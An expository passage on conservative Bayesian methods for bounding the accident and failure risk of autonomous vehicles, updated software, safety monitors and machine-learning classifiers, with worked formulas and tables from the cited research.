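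Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2021), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, apply the same reasoning to autonomous vehicles. They call it confidence bootstrapping: a little confidence justifies a little operation, and if no accident happens, that operation justifies more. The decision-maker chooses an acceptable chance of operating without an accident for the next period. This chance and the prior belief that the system is fault-free determine how much further the fleet can drive, as a multiple k of what it has already driven. That further distance or time is the confidence horizon.

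If the fleet stays the same size, the multiple also applies to calendar time. With k = 5, two months without an accident support the next ten. A growing fleet uses up its allowance faster. When a factory adds vehicles at a steady rate, total operation grows with the square of the time, t, since production began. The horizon, h, therefore satisfies

(t + h)² = (k + 1) × t², so h = (√(k + 1) − 1) × t.

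For k = 5, one year of production supports a prediction of failure-free operation for about another year and a half, at any production rate. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) calculates the prior belief needed for different horizons.

| Future operation, as a multiple of past operation (k) | Multiple in calendar time, with steady production | Belief needed for 90% chance of no accident | For 95% | For 99% |
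|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.32 | 86% | 93% | 99% |
| 5 | 1.45 | 84% | 92% | 98% |
| 1 | 0.41 | 67% | 82% | 96% |
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 26% | 50% | 86% |
| 0.04 | 0.02 | 1% | 7% | 53% |

A weak belief that the software is fault-free supports only a little further operation. An assessor who thinks this is 7% likely, and wants a 95% chance of no accident, can let the fleet drive only another 4% of the distance it has already covered.

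The 2022 paper also simulates a fleet of vehicles for a restricted site such as a mine. Five vehicles run for two years without an accident. The assessor is 92% confident that the software is fault-free and wants a 95% chance of no accident in future operation. If the fleet stays at five, the horizon over which that chance holds is ten years. If a factory starts adding ten vehicles a month, the horizon drops to ten months. If it adds three a month for the first year and ten a month after that, the horizon stays above 15 months. A manufacturer can therefore control the risk by choosing how fast to expand the fleet.

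California already licenses driverless cars in stages. In June 2025, 30 operators had permission to test with a safety driver, six to test without one and three to deploy, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *Conceptual Safety-Focused AV Permitting Framework*.

### The risk in the first steps

Bootstrapping needs a record of failure-free operation to start from, and before the first demand there is none. In the worst case, faulty software fails immediately, so the guaranteed chance of surviving even one demand is only p. This happened with the Ariane 5 rocket, where the initial version of the control system was certain to destroy the rocket despite expensive development and verification.

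In Bishop and colleagues' example for public roads, a decision-maker is 80% confident that a car's accident rate is at most one in 100 million kilometres, and wants a 90% chance of no accident in each period. The rate is low enough to treat as zero during early tests, which gives k = 3. One car drives for a month, three for the next month and nine for the month after. These 13 vehicle-months then support another 39, which nine cars would complete in 4.3 months.

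The calculation does not cover the first month, for which the guaranteed chance of no accidents is 80%, not 90%. The developer needs other evidence for that month, or a safety driver who can prevent accidents. Each later step allows up to a 10% chance of an accident, but the total chance of an accident across all stages cannot exceed the original 20% doubt, as long as the 80% belief still amounts to a belief in no accidents.

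The doubt also dominates the risk of a single early trip. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, consider a system whose assessors are 99% confident of a pfd of at most 10⁻⁹ and certain that it is no worse than 10⁻³. The highest average probability of an accident on the next demand is

0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁵,

ten thousand times the official claim. Tightening the claim to 10⁻¹² would make almost no difference, since nearly all the risk comes from the chance that the claim is wrong.

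A backup claim reduces this early risk much more. Strigini imagines that 90% of newly certified airliner types have an accident probability of at most 10⁻⁷ per flight, and the other 10% have a probability of 10⁻². A new type's accident risk is then about 10⁻³ per flight. If separate evidence shows that the probability is at most 10⁻⁴ even when the main claim is wrong, the risk drops to about 10⁻⁵. Strigini thinks regulators are therefore right to welcome safety analysis that looks superfluous if the main claim is true.

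Philip Koopman, a specialist in autonomous vehicle safety, rejects this use of public roads. In the talk *Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* (2022), Koopman argues that bootstrapping from test miles exposes other road users to undue risk, even when developers believe the software is "probably perfect". Koopman argues that phased deployment has the same problem. The slides, *Test-centric safety assurance* (2022), call "safety testing" without a driver unsafe. Koopman would instead bootstrap on the safety case, the structured argument that the vehicle is safe.

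Showing mathematically that the chance of an accident is at most 10% does not justify making pedestrians bear that chance for the sake of a test, so this objection remains. But the calculation does make the risk explicit, which a developer who just adds cars after each month without an accident may never do.

### After an accident

If the software causes an accident, it was not fault-free, and the guaranteed chance of future survival falls to zero. Strigini and Povyakalo see this as an advantage because it matches engineering practice. After an accident, engineers normally take the product out of service and repair it, which creates a new product with a new prior. Otherwise, they have to show that the design was not to blame or that the fault causes failures rarely enough to be acceptable.

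An assessor can prepare for this by stating fallback beliefs in advance. In one of Salako and Muhammad's examples, the assessor is 90% confident that the software is fault-free and has further beliefs that the pfd, if not zero, is very small. The weakest of these limits the pfd to 10⁻⁵. After a failure, a long enough record of successes can raise the guaranteed chance of surviving 10,000 demands to 90.5%. If the weakest limit is 10⁻³ instead, no record can raise that chance above 0.005%.

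A large fleet of cars will eventually have accidents even if the cars are acceptably safe. A car type that averages one serious accident per 100 million kilometres has only a 0.1% chance of having one in its first 100,000 kilometres, so an accident that early is a strong warning. The chance rises to 10% after 10 million kilometres and 50% after 70 million. Bishop and colleagues admit their method is inadequate for this middle period, when a few accidents have happened but too few to measure the rate with ordinary statistics.

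### What could justify a belief in fault-freeness

The method depends on p, the probability that the software has no faults. Strigini and Povyakalo suggest two kinds of argument for p, one based on the track record of similar products and the other on the share of faults that an organisation's verification usually catches. For example, if developers expect two faults on average before verification, and verification catches 95% of them, 0.1 remain on average. Under a Poisson model, the chance that none remain is e^(−0.1), or about 90%.

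The chance that a program has no faults depends heavily on its size. The best projects that Ladkin cites had between one fault per 25,000 lines of code and one per 4,000. At those rates, a program of 1,000 lines has a 78% to 96% chance of having no faults, but one of 100,000 lines has at most a 2% chance. These figures include faults of every kind, so the chance of no dangerous faults is higher, but they show why the argument suits small programs.

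Formal proof can raise p, though Zhao allows for errors in both the proving software and the specification. If the belief that the software is fault-free depends on ten claims, each with a 1% chance of being false, a cautious assessor who adds up these doubts is left with 90% confidence. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* used this method on part of its example argument and got a confidence of zero.

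One check is to have a separate team try to refute the claim by building a "countercase", as *Assurance 2.0* (2020) recommends. Another is to ask certifiers about frequencies. In experiments Rushby proposed, they would estimate how many of 100 systems that met a given set of objectives might ever fail because of a mistake in their detailed requirements.

Nobody can know that past products were fault-free, only that they ran for a long time without failing. Strigini and Povyakalo therefore also allow a belief that the pfd is at most some tiny value instead of exactly zero. The lower bound on the predicted probability of failure-free operation then falls slowly as the number of demands grows. If the value is 10⁻⁸, the bound falls by 1% over a million demands and by 63% over 100 million. They acknowledge that general evidence about how well development methods work is not widely available, and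 expect the approach to be most useful, for now, to organisations that keep their own good records.

### Learned components

It is very hard to argue that a component trained by machine learning is fault-free, because its developers have usually measured how often it makes mistakes. If an image classifier has mislabelled one test picture in a thousand, its probability of never mislabelling a picture is zero, and the guarantee no longer holds. Repairs are also less reliable than for ordinary software. Bishop and colleagues warn that trying to remove defects from a learned system may just make its pfd go up and down.

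The assessor can still make a claim about the whole vehicle, because a mislabelled picture need not cause an accident. Many developers add a safety monitor, a separate subsystem that detects danger and can take emergency action. A monitor that brakes when a laser sensor detects a fixed obstacle is simple in principle, and Bishop and colleagues think it plausible that such monitors have a high probability of being fault-free in a mine or a factory. They do not claim this for cars on public roads, where dangerous situations can be too complex for a simple monitor to detect or resolve, and where the car must also get passengers to their destination in a reasonable time.

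For those cars, the remaining option is to assume that the accident probability is very small but not zero. This works for short periods, but no record of accident-free driving can bring the predicted risk below the stated limit. Manufacturers would have to keep tightening the limit with other evidence, such as simulated driving and proofs of particular safety properties. Bishop and colleagues do not settle how far this could extend the method.

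## Conservative claims for autonomous vehicles and changing software

For a car on public roads, an assessor has to work with an accident probability that is very small but not zero. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, applied CBI to road testing on this basis. They also allowed for accidents during the test, whereas earlier forms of CBI covered only failure-free records. In 2020, Zhao and colleagues extended the method to cars whose software or surroundings change. They consider five questions:

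- How many miles without a death support a given claim?
- How many miles support it if people have died?
- How many extra miles make up for one new death?
- How many new miles does a car need when it moves to another city?
- How many does it need when its software changes?

The measure is the probability of failure per mile (pfm), where a failure is a death. The pfm for human drivers, taken from RAND, is 1.09 × 10⁻⁸.

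### What the assessor believes before road testing

The assessor gives a probability, θ, that the engineers have met their target. In the main example, θ is 90% and the target is a pfm of at most 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰, a hundred times better than human drivers. The assessor is also certain that the pfm is no lower than 10⁻¹⁵, because a tyre or an engine can fail on a highway even if the software is perfect.

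The 90% is hard to justify from the learned parts of the car, since nobody can yet prove that their design is correct. Zhao and colleagues expect the justification to come mainly from simple safety monitors, which engineers can verify by conventional methods.

The model treats each mile as an independent trial with the same pfm, although developers update their cars during testing. The defence is that a safety monitor might keep the overall accident rate steady while the learned parts change. Zhao and colleagues call this only a first approximation, because a change in the learned parts also changes the dangers the monitor has to handle.

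### Miles with and without a death

The table extends their comparison of methods, using the same formulas. It shows the miles needed for 95% confidence.

| Method | No worse than human drivers, no deaths | No worse than human drivers, one death | Pfm at most 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰, no deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | 275 million | 435 million | 25 billion |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 275 million | 435 million | 25 billion |
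| Bayesian, Jeffreys prior | 176 million | 358 million | 16 billion |
| CBI, 90% belief in the target | 69 million | 1.56 billion | 68 billion |
| CBI, 10% belief in the target | 476 million | 1.96 billion | 467 billion |

If nobody dies, the lower limit has no effect and the basic CBI theorem applies. A 90% belief that the target is met then cuts the mileage needed for the human-level claim to a quarter of the classical figure, while a 10% belief raises it to about 70% above that figure. A 90% belief reduces the mileage only when the claimed bound is more than about a third above the target, which is not the case in the last column.

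One death reverses the advantage. The classical requirement rises by 58%, but the CBI requirement with a 90% belief becomes more than 22 times as large. The chance of exactly one death in n miles is close to n × pfm × e^(−n × pfm), and the worst case follows in three steps:

1. The 90% can lie anywhere from 10⁻¹⁵ up to the target. A death is least likely at 10⁻¹⁵, so the worst-case prior puts all of it there.
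2. The other 10% lies just above the human rate, h, where a death is much less surprising.
3. For 95% confidence, the first possibility must outweigh the second by 19 to 1, so 0.9 × 10⁻¹⁵ = 19 × 0.1 × h × e^(−hn).

Solving for n gives

n = ln(19/9 × h/10⁻¹⁵) / h = 16.95 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 1.56 billion miles.

The lower limit, which made no difference before the death, now largely determines the required distance. If the assessor could justify a limit of 10⁻¹² instead of 10⁻¹⁵, the distance would drop to about 920 million miles, and with 10⁻¹⁰ it would be about 500 million. With no lower limit, as in the basic case of CBI, no distance would be enough.

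A limit of 10⁻¹⁵ seems much too low if the count includes every fatal crash that involves the car. Even a perfect car would encounter drivers like those who caused Waymo's two known fatal crashes. An assessor who took this into account would raise the limit and perhaps choose a less ambitious target.

The requirements are even stricter after many deaths. Zhao and colleagues consider a record with 43 deaths and a claimed pfm of at most 8.72 × 10⁻⁹, which is 20% below the human rate. Supporting this claim takes 6.4 billion miles with a uniform prior and 79 billion with CBI. They argue that the difference serves public safety, because CBI adds no hidden optimism. But 43 deaths in 79 billion miles is a rate one-sixteenth of the claimed bound, so the data alone would be convincing. CBI requires so many miles because the stated beliefs allow the 90% prior probability to sit at 10⁻¹⁵, a value that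 the first few deaths make extremely implausible.

They also list RAND's figure of 5 billion miles as the classical requirement, but that distance supports only the weaker claim that such cars beat the human rate. Showing that the rate is below 8.72 × 10⁻⁹ takes about 6.4 billion miles with the classical method, the same as with the uniform prior.

### Making up for one death

Suppose a company's cars drive some distance without a death, and then one person dies. Investigators find no design fault, so the company attributes the death to bad luck and asks to continue testing until the evidence again supports its original claim. The table applies the same formula with a 90% belief in the target.

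| Miles before the death | Pfm bound they supported at 95% | Extra miles needed to restore it |
|---|---|---|
| 69 million | 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.5 billion |
| 1 billion | 8.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 16 billion |
| 10 billion | 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 60 billion |
| 20 billion | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 66 billion |
| 100 billion | 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 9 billion |

At first, the longer the record before a death, the more miles the company needs to restore its claim, because the claim is stricter. For records beyond about 20 billion miles, the number of miles needed falls, and for extremely long records it settles at 9.2 billion, the average distance between deaths for a car exactly at the target. Even the 1.5 billion miles in the top row would take about seven years at Waymo's pace in early 2026, and the software would have to stay the same throughout.

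### Disengagements and the growth trend

Deaths are too rare to reveal a trend, so researchers often study disengagements, in which a human driver takes over from the automated system. Zhao and colleagues analysed 528 disengagements that Waymo reported to California over 51 months. The reports gave only monthly totals, so the researchers placed the events at random within each month and repeated this to see how much the placement mattered. They then fitted eight reliability growth models and used them to predict, after each disengagement, how far the cars would go before the next one.

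The models disagreed, so Zhao and colleagues checked their calibration. If a model is well calibrated, about half the actual distances between disengagements are shorter than its predicted median, and about a tenth are shorter than its predicted 10th percentile. Most of the models were consistently too optimistic or too pessimistic. Using each model's past errors to correct its later predictions removed most of the bias in most models and brought the forecasts closer together. By the end of the record, the best estimate of the median distance to the next disengagement was 7,000 to 8,000 miles.

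Disengagement data helps a company plan its testing, but it is poor evidence about deaths, which for human drivers occur about once every 92 million miles. Safety drivers sometimes take over unnecessarily, for instance because the ride is uncomfortable. They can also miss a danger that the car also missed, and avoid a crash only by luck. As the car improves, they may trust it more and watch the road less, so disengagements can fall partly because drivers are supervising less carefully. Zhao and colleagues add that treating the disengagement rate as a measure of safety gives companies an incentive to improve that rate instead of safety.

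Even with perfect data, a downward trend shows only that updates have helped on the whole. Any one of them, including the latest, may have made the car worse, and a growth model cannot detect this until failures start to arrive sooner than it predicted. This matters because safety depends on the version now on the road. Zhao and colleagues see a possible use for growth models as a source of prior beliefs for CBI, but someone would first have to check that statements made with 99% confidence are right about 99% of the time, which researchers have rarely done.

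### Carrying evidence over to a new version

Strictly, an updated car is a new system, and IEC 61508 accepts service history only for an identical system under identical conditions of use. In *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) think an engineer could reasonably object that this is too strict. Small changes can ruin a system's reliability but rarely do, so the old record is still relevant, though somewhat less so.

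To use the old record, the assessor states a probability, φ, that the new version's pfm is no higher than the old version's. Zhao and colleagues find that the worst-case prior then allows three possibilities, shown here for θ = 90% and φ = 80%:

- Both versions are exactly at the target (70%).
- Both versions are just worse than human drivers (10%).
- The old version is almost perfect, with a pfm of 10⁻¹⁵, and the new one is just worse than human drivers (20%).

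Fatality-free miles driven by the old version make the second possibility less likely, but only the new version's own miles can do the same for the third. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough for 95% confidence that it is no worse than human drivers. The table shows how much of that confidence carries over to the new version.

| Belief that the new version is no worse (φ) | Confidence in the new version before it drives | New miles without a death for 95% |
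|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | None |
| 99% | 94% | 19 million |
| 95% | 90% | 72 million |
| 90% | 84% | 117 million |
| 80% | 74% | 177 million |
| 50% | 42% | 303 million |

With φ at 100%, each old mile counts as much as a new one. A "proven in use" argument that adds the old miles to the new is therefore valid only if the update certainly did no harm. A doubt of 1% adds 19 million miles to the requirement. Small doubts also accumulate over a series of updates. If each of twelve monthly updates has a 1% chance of making the car worse, the assessor can justify only 88% confidence that the latest version is no worse than the one from a year earlier. The formula then requires about 130 million new miles.

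If φ is 95% or less, the new version needs more miles than the old one did, which seems absurd for a version that is probably better. This happens because the assessor had a direct 90% belief that the old version met the target, but the belief about the new one comes only from comparing it with the old. If the development work also justifies a 90% belief that the new version meets the target, the assessor should state it. Salako and colleagues examine this case with the human rate rounded to 10⁻⁸ and the target to 10⁻¹⁰. By their formulas, when φ is 95% and the old version has driven 75.5 million miles, the extra belief cuts the miles the new version needs from 79 million to 51 million.

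### When the old record is too good

A longer record for the old version helps only up to a point. In the same example, the new version's requirement is lowest, at about 17 million miles, when the old version has driven about 460 million. Beyond that, each additional old mile slightly increases the requirement, which grows without limit as the old record lengthens. This happens because a longer record makes the assessor surer that the old version was excellent, and the worst-case prior assigns all the remaining doubt about the update to the case where an excellent old version has an inadequate successor.

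Salako and colleagues expect readers to object that experience does not support such a pattern. They agree but note that nothing the assessor has stated rules it out. An assessor who finds the result absurd should look for evidence that excludes the pattern and state this as a further belief. For instance, they may be able to argue that the update was as likely to help a very good old version as a poor one. Salako and colleagues include a limited form of this belief, which reduces the number of new miles needed after a long old record, though that number still eventually rises. They warn against choosing whichever form of belief gives the best result.

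### What can support the belief, and what it leaves out

The grounds for φ depend on the type of change. If developers have fixed a known fault, φ depends on how often similar fixes have made things worse. If they have added an independent safety monitor, the new version should fail only where the old one would have, so φ can be very high. A replacement built by better methods is less certain to be an improvement, because it may be worse than those methods usually produce, or the old version may be better than its methods usually produced.

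Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, suggest 50% as a conservative value of φ for bug fixes, since programmers fix bugs more often than they make the software worse. In the table above, a φ of 50% requires 303 million new miles, which is more than the classical method needs with no prior belief, so an assessor who can't justify a higher φ should probably discard the old record.

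Being certain that the new system is no worse than the old one helps little if the assessor's stated beliefs about the old system are too limited. Littlewood and colleagues consider an assessor who is 99% confident that the old system's probability of failure on demand (pfd) is at most 10⁻³. After the new system passes 10,000 tests, its average pfd in the worst case is still about 10⁻³, because the old system's pfd could be 10⁻³ and the new system might be no better. If the assessor also gives the old system a 50% chance of having no faults, the worst-case average falls to 2.8 × 10⁻⁵.

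Littlewood and colleagues prove that using the whole probability distribution for the old system's pfd as the prior for the new system is too optimistic, even when the new system is certainly no worse. In one of their examples, the old system's average pfd is about 10⁻³ and the new system passes 100,000 tests. This prior gives the new system an average pfd of 8.9 × 10⁻⁶, while the worst case is 2.6 × 10⁻⁵, about three times higher.

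Under the borrowed prior, if the old system was bad, the new one may be equally bad, and the tests would soon expose that. But a new system that is no worse than the old one may also be moderately better. Its developers may have removed the faults that cause frequent failures but left the rarer ones, which might not cause a failure until after the tests.

Researchers have since looked for ways to learn more from operation before a change. *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) extended the results for improved vehicles. *Using Pre Change Operational Evidence For Predicting Post Change Reliability* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou and Strigini, 2024) added a prior belief that the software is fault-free, which helps most when the changed system has little operation of its own.

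Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, criticise the usual practice of reusing old evidence in full or discarding it. In their example, the software stays the same but the season changes from winter to summer. They calculate that 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios can replace about 120 summer ones, and that further winter scenarios add less and less. They set φ at 90% because hazardous scenarios make up 9% of summer driving, compared with 14% of winter driving. This difference is a good reason to expect summer driving to be safer, but it does not determine how confident the assessor should be, and a φ of 80% or 95% would be just as easy to defend.

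## Conservative claims for machine-learning classifiers

A change of season can also affect how well a car recognises what is in its camera images. Many cars do this with a classifier, a program that sorts each input into one of a few classes, such as "red light" and "green light". Developers train a classifier on labelled examples instead of writing out its rules. They then report its accuracy, the share of examples it classifies correctly in a separate labelled collection (the test set). It is rarely plausible that a classifier is fault-free, so an assessor has to estimate how often it will fail in use.

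### Why test accuracy is not a reliability figure

Accuracy estimates reliability only if the test set follows the operational profile, and developers often have good reasons to build test sets that don't. They may collect equal numbers of each class to check the rare ones, or look for hard cases that expose weaknesses. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, compares such testing to a driving lesson, in which the instructor keeps returning to the manoeuvres the learner finds difficult, rather than a driving test, in which the examiner tries to reproduce ordinary driving.

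The mix of inputs can greatly change a model's failure rate. Zhao cites GPT-4o, a language model that scored 90.9% on one reading-comprehension test and 55.2% on another. If nine in ten of a user's questions resemble the first test and the rest resemble the second, the model fails on about 13% of the questions. If the proportions are reversed, it fails on about 41%.

Accuracy also gives all errors equal weight. If a car's classifier mistakes a red light for green, the car may drive into crossing traffic, whereas the opposite mistake delays it by a few seconds. Even a useless system can have high accuracy. If one situation in a thousand is dangerous, an alarm that never sounds is 99.9% accurate.

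### Adding up errors cell by cell

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers*, estimate the probability of misclassification per input, which is the chance that the classifier mislabels one input drawn at random from the operational profile. It is the classifier's equivalent of a probability of failure on demand (pfd). Their method has four steps:

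1. Divide the space of possible inputs into cells so small that all the inputs in a cell have the same true label. This relies on inputs of different classes being some minimum distance apart, as earlier researchers had found in several image collections.
2. Estimate each cell's weight, the probability that the next input falls in it, by fitting a smooth curve to data from use.
3. Estimate each cell's error probability by running the classifier on random inputs from the cell and counting the wrong answers.
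4. Multiply each cell's weight by its error probability and add up the products.

The table works through an invented traffic-light classifier with only three cells.

| Cell | Weight in use | Error probability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green light | 0.50 | 0.002 | 0.0010 |
| Red light, ordinary conditions | 0.40 | 0.001 | 0.0004 |
| Red light, low sun | 0.10 | 0.020 | 0.0020 |
| Whole classifier | 1.00 | | 0.0034 |

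The classifier mislabels 34 inputs in 10,000, including 24 dangerous errors in which it mistakes a red light for green. A test set with equal numbers from each cell would give an error rate of 0.0077, more than twice the true rate of 0.0034, while one with no pictures taken in low sun would give 0.0016, less than half the true rate. In winter, the sun might be low for 30% of inputs and the share of ordinary red lights might fall to 20%. The same classifier would then mislabel 72 inputs in 10,000.

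To attach a confidence level, the assessor also needs to know how uncertain each estimate is. Zhao and colleagues treat all the estimates as independent, so each cell adds the following to the variance of the total:

error² × variance of weight + weight² × variance of error + variance of weight × variance of error.

Suppose the assessor has tried 10,000 random inputs in each cell, and each weight has a standard error of 0.02. The variance of the total is then about 2.5 × 10⁻⁷, and its square root, the standard error, is 0.0005. The 97.5% upper bound is

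0.0034 + 1.96 × 0.0005 ≈ 0.0044.

Nearly two-thirds of the variance comes from not knowing how often the sun is low. Running the classifier on more pictures would do nothing to reduce that part. (The weights can't really be independent, since they have to add up to one. Zhao and colleagues concede that independence is hard to justify and use it as a first approximation.)

### The case studies

Their main example is a challenge set by the engineering company Siemens Mobility, in which a classifier must sort points in a square into two classes. The estimated separation between the classes was 0.004013, so they divided the square into 62,500 cells with sides of 0.004. They also tried two synthetic sets of points and two standard image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR10 (small photographs).

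| Data | Error on the test set | Average over cells, equally weighted | Misclassification per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens points | 1.8% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| Synthetic points, sparse | 8.0% | 0.80% | 0.83% |
| Synthetic points, dense | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% |
| MNIST digits | 2.4% | 10.7% | 3.7% |
| CIFAR10 photographs | 8.5% | 23.8% | 23.4% |

In the Siemens data, weighting the cells by use raises the error from 0.30% to 0.49%, because the boundary between the classes runs through the part of the square where inputs are most common.

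The gap between 0.49% and the test error of 1.8% is harder to explain. The method assumes that the available data follow the operational profile. If the test points do too, both figures estimate the same quantity and should roughly agree. One likely cause is that the method takes the classifier's own majority answer as the true label in cells with no labelled data, so a classifier that is wrong throughout such a cell gets a perfect score there. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong assumption if the classifier performs very badly in some regions.

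The published upper bound for the Siemens data, 0.4899%, also looks too low, as it is barely above the estimate of 0.4891%. That bound fits the other published figures only if 0.000004, which is labelled as the variance, is really a standard deviation. If it is a variance, the bound should be about 0.88%.

For the images, the method gives a higher error than the test set does, because it tries many slightly altered versions of each picture and image classifiers often mislabel these. Whether this estimate is more realistic depends on which alterations occur in use. The method assumes that all inputs within a cell are equally likely, but rain on a lens or a change of light doesn't produce them with equal probability.

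### Too many cells to test

The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. A point in a square has two dimensions, while an MNIST digit has 784, one for each pixel. Dividing each pixel's range into just two parts would make about 10²³⁶ cells.

Zhao and colleagues therefore used a neural network to compress each picture to 8 numbers for MNIST and 16 for CIFAR10, and estimated the weights in this smaller space. They tested only the most heavily weighted cells, 170,000 for MNIST and 23,000 for CIFAR10. At the speeds they report, this would take about 20 hours of computing for MNIST and 43 for CIFAR10. They left out the variances for the images, so these estimates have no upper bound.

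Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, calculate a bound by testing a random sample of cells and taking a weighted average of the results. The bound accounts only for the uncertainty from sampling the cells. They assume that errors in the weights and in the estimated error probabilities of individual cells are negligible, but in the three-cell example the largest source of uncertainty was a weight.

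Dong and colleagues applied this to a simulated underwater robot that recognised six objects, including a pipe and an oil barrel, and to a real ground robot that recognised five kinds of traffic sign. Training on deliberately altered pictures reduced misclassification for the underwater robot. For the ground robot, the same training cut average precision, a measure of accuracy on ordinary pictures, from 0.98 to about 0.81. They warn that this kind of loss can make a classifier less reliable overall.

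Using fewer, broader cells would avoid the explosion. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) does this for groups of language-model agents, forming cells from features such as task type and difficulty. It also allows for uncertainty about how often each kind of task occurs. However, the inputs in a broad cell have to be about equally hard, and someone has to check that they are.

### From a misclassification figure to a safety argument

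Dong and colleagues also ask how low the misclassification figure must be. They start with the hazards of the whole robot and trace each one back to its causes. In one chain, the underwater robot mislabels a piece of equipment, navigates erratically and comes too close to it. A fault tree combines such chains, and engineers can use it to derive a limit for the classifier from the tolerable probability of the hazard. To argue that the classifier meets this limit, the assessor defends each of the four steps of the cell method.

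The argument does not set an actual limit. Dong and colleagues suggest requiring the robot to be at least as safe as the human divers and remote operators who do the work now, but there is little data on how safe those people are. The argument also covers only the labelling of objects. Separate arguments would be needed to show that the robot locates objects correctly, detects them in time and keeps track of them.

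The cell method has another limitation for very reliable classifiers. If the classifier gets every sampled input in a cell right, the estimated error and variance for that cell are both zero. If this happened in every cell, the upper bound would also be zero, which no finite test can support according to the rule of three. Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) is designed for records with few or no failures.

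### A safety monitor with two kinds of error

Salako and Muhammad apply CBI to a safety monitor in an autonomous vehicle. Each time the car's main software proposes a manoeuvre, the monitor either allows it or intervenes. The monitor can err by intervening when the manoeuvre is safe (a false alarm) or by allowing a dangerous one (a miss). On any one decision, the probability of a false alarm is P and the probability of a miss is Q. The claim is that the total error probability, P + Q, is at most some bound b.

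Both are fractions of all decisions, including the many in which there is no danger. If one situation in a thousand is dangerous, a monitor that misses every danger still has a Q of only 0.001.

The evidence is a log of decisions, each checked against the right answer. When the monitor allowed a manoeuvre, later events usually show whether that was safe. When it intervened, the assessor has to work out what would otherwise have happened, because a safe outcome after braking doesn't prove that braking was necessary.

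The assessor can state three kinds of prior belief:

- With probability a, the total error probability meets an engineering target stricter than b.
- The total error probability is certainly no lower than some tiny floor, because no classifier is perfect.
- Each type of error has its own floor. This is a stronger belief than a floor on the total, and it needs separate evidence about false alarms and misses.

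The past performance of similar systems can support a floor on the error rate. For example, a comparison of 16 leading pedestrian detectors on six image datasets found that errors persisted.

Salako and Muhammad prove four theorems, one for each combination of log and floor. The log may record the type of each error or only that an error occurred, and the assessor may have a floor on the total or on each type. In all four cases, the guaranteed confidence in the claim has the same form as in the basic theorem of CBI:

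a × L₂ / [a × L₂ + (1 − a) × L₁].

Here L₂ is the lowest probability of the observed record among monitors that meet the target, and L₁ is the highest probability of the same record among monitors that fail the claim. The theorems differ in the record they use and in the values of P and Q that the floors allow.

### No errors, then one

In Salako and Muhammad's example, the assessor is 90% confident that the total error probability is at most 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ and wants 95% confidence in the claim. The figures come from the road-testing example, with decisions in place of miles. Salako and Muhammad chose them for illustration and did not derive them from accident rates.

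If the monitor makes no errors, all four theorems give the same answer. The chance of n correct decisions is (1 − P − Q)^n, which depends only on the sum P + Q, so knowing how errors divide into types does not change the result. For a bound of 1.09 × 10⁻⁸, the requirement is 69 million correct decisions, the same number as in road testing. One car making ten decisions a second would reach it in 80 days.

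Now suppose the monitor makes one error, and the log shows that it was a false alarm. An assessor who has set a floor only on the total loses all confidence in the claim, for good:

1. A floor of 10⁻¹⁵ on the total allows a monitor that never raises false alarms and misses a danger with probability 10⁻¹⁵. The worst-case prior puts the whole 90% there.
2. Such a monitor could not have raised the false alarm, so the 90% drops out.
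3. Only the other 10% remains, and all of it counts against the claim. Further correct decisions can't help, because Bayes' theorem never revives a possibility that the evidence has ruled out.

If the error had been a miss, the worst-case prior would have made misses impossible instead.

This result does not apply if the assessor's log records only that one error occurred, without specifying its type. Under the same prior, the error might have been a miss, which has a tiny but nonzero probability. The 90% is then reduced but not eliminated, and enough correct decisions can restore it.

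Setting a floor on the probability of each type of error also prevents the collapse, because every type is then possible. The table applies the theorems with floors of 10⁻¹⁵ and shows how many more correct decisions are needed after an error to restore 95% confidence in the claim that the record supported before it.

| Correct decisions before the error | Type not recorded, floor on total | Type known, floor on each type | Type known, floor on total |
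|---|---|---|---|
| 69 million | 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion | No number is enough |
| 1 billion | 16 billion | 18 billion | No number is enough |
| 10 billion | 60 billion | 160 billion | No number is enough |
| 100 billion | 9 billion | 1.6 trillion | No number is enough |
| 900 billion | 9 billion | 14 trillion | No number is enough |

With a floor on each error type, recording the type makes almost no difference in the top row but changes the result by a factor of about 1,500 in the bottom row. When the log gives only the total, a very low error probability fits the long run of successes well but makes the one error surprising, while a higher probability, at the engineering target, makes the error unsurprising but fits the successes less well. The worst-case prior can therefore make either the error or the successes fit poorly, but not both. When the log gives the type, the prior can put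 the false-alarm probability at its floor and let the miss probability make up the rest of the target. Both the error and the successes then fit a good monitor poorly, and this matters more as the record gets longer.

### Why a coarse log can mislead

CBI's guarantee covers only the record the assessor supplies, so it doesn't allow for detail missing from a coarse log. For any one prior, the confidence based on an untyped record is a weighted average of the confidences based on each possible division into types. Since an average can't be lower than its lowest member, the coarse result may be higher than the one the full record would justify.

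If the floor applies only to the total, an assessor who has seen one error of unknown type may still have a respectable guarantee, but learning the type reduces that guarantee to zero, whichever type it was. A manufacturer would therefore do better by not recording the error's type.

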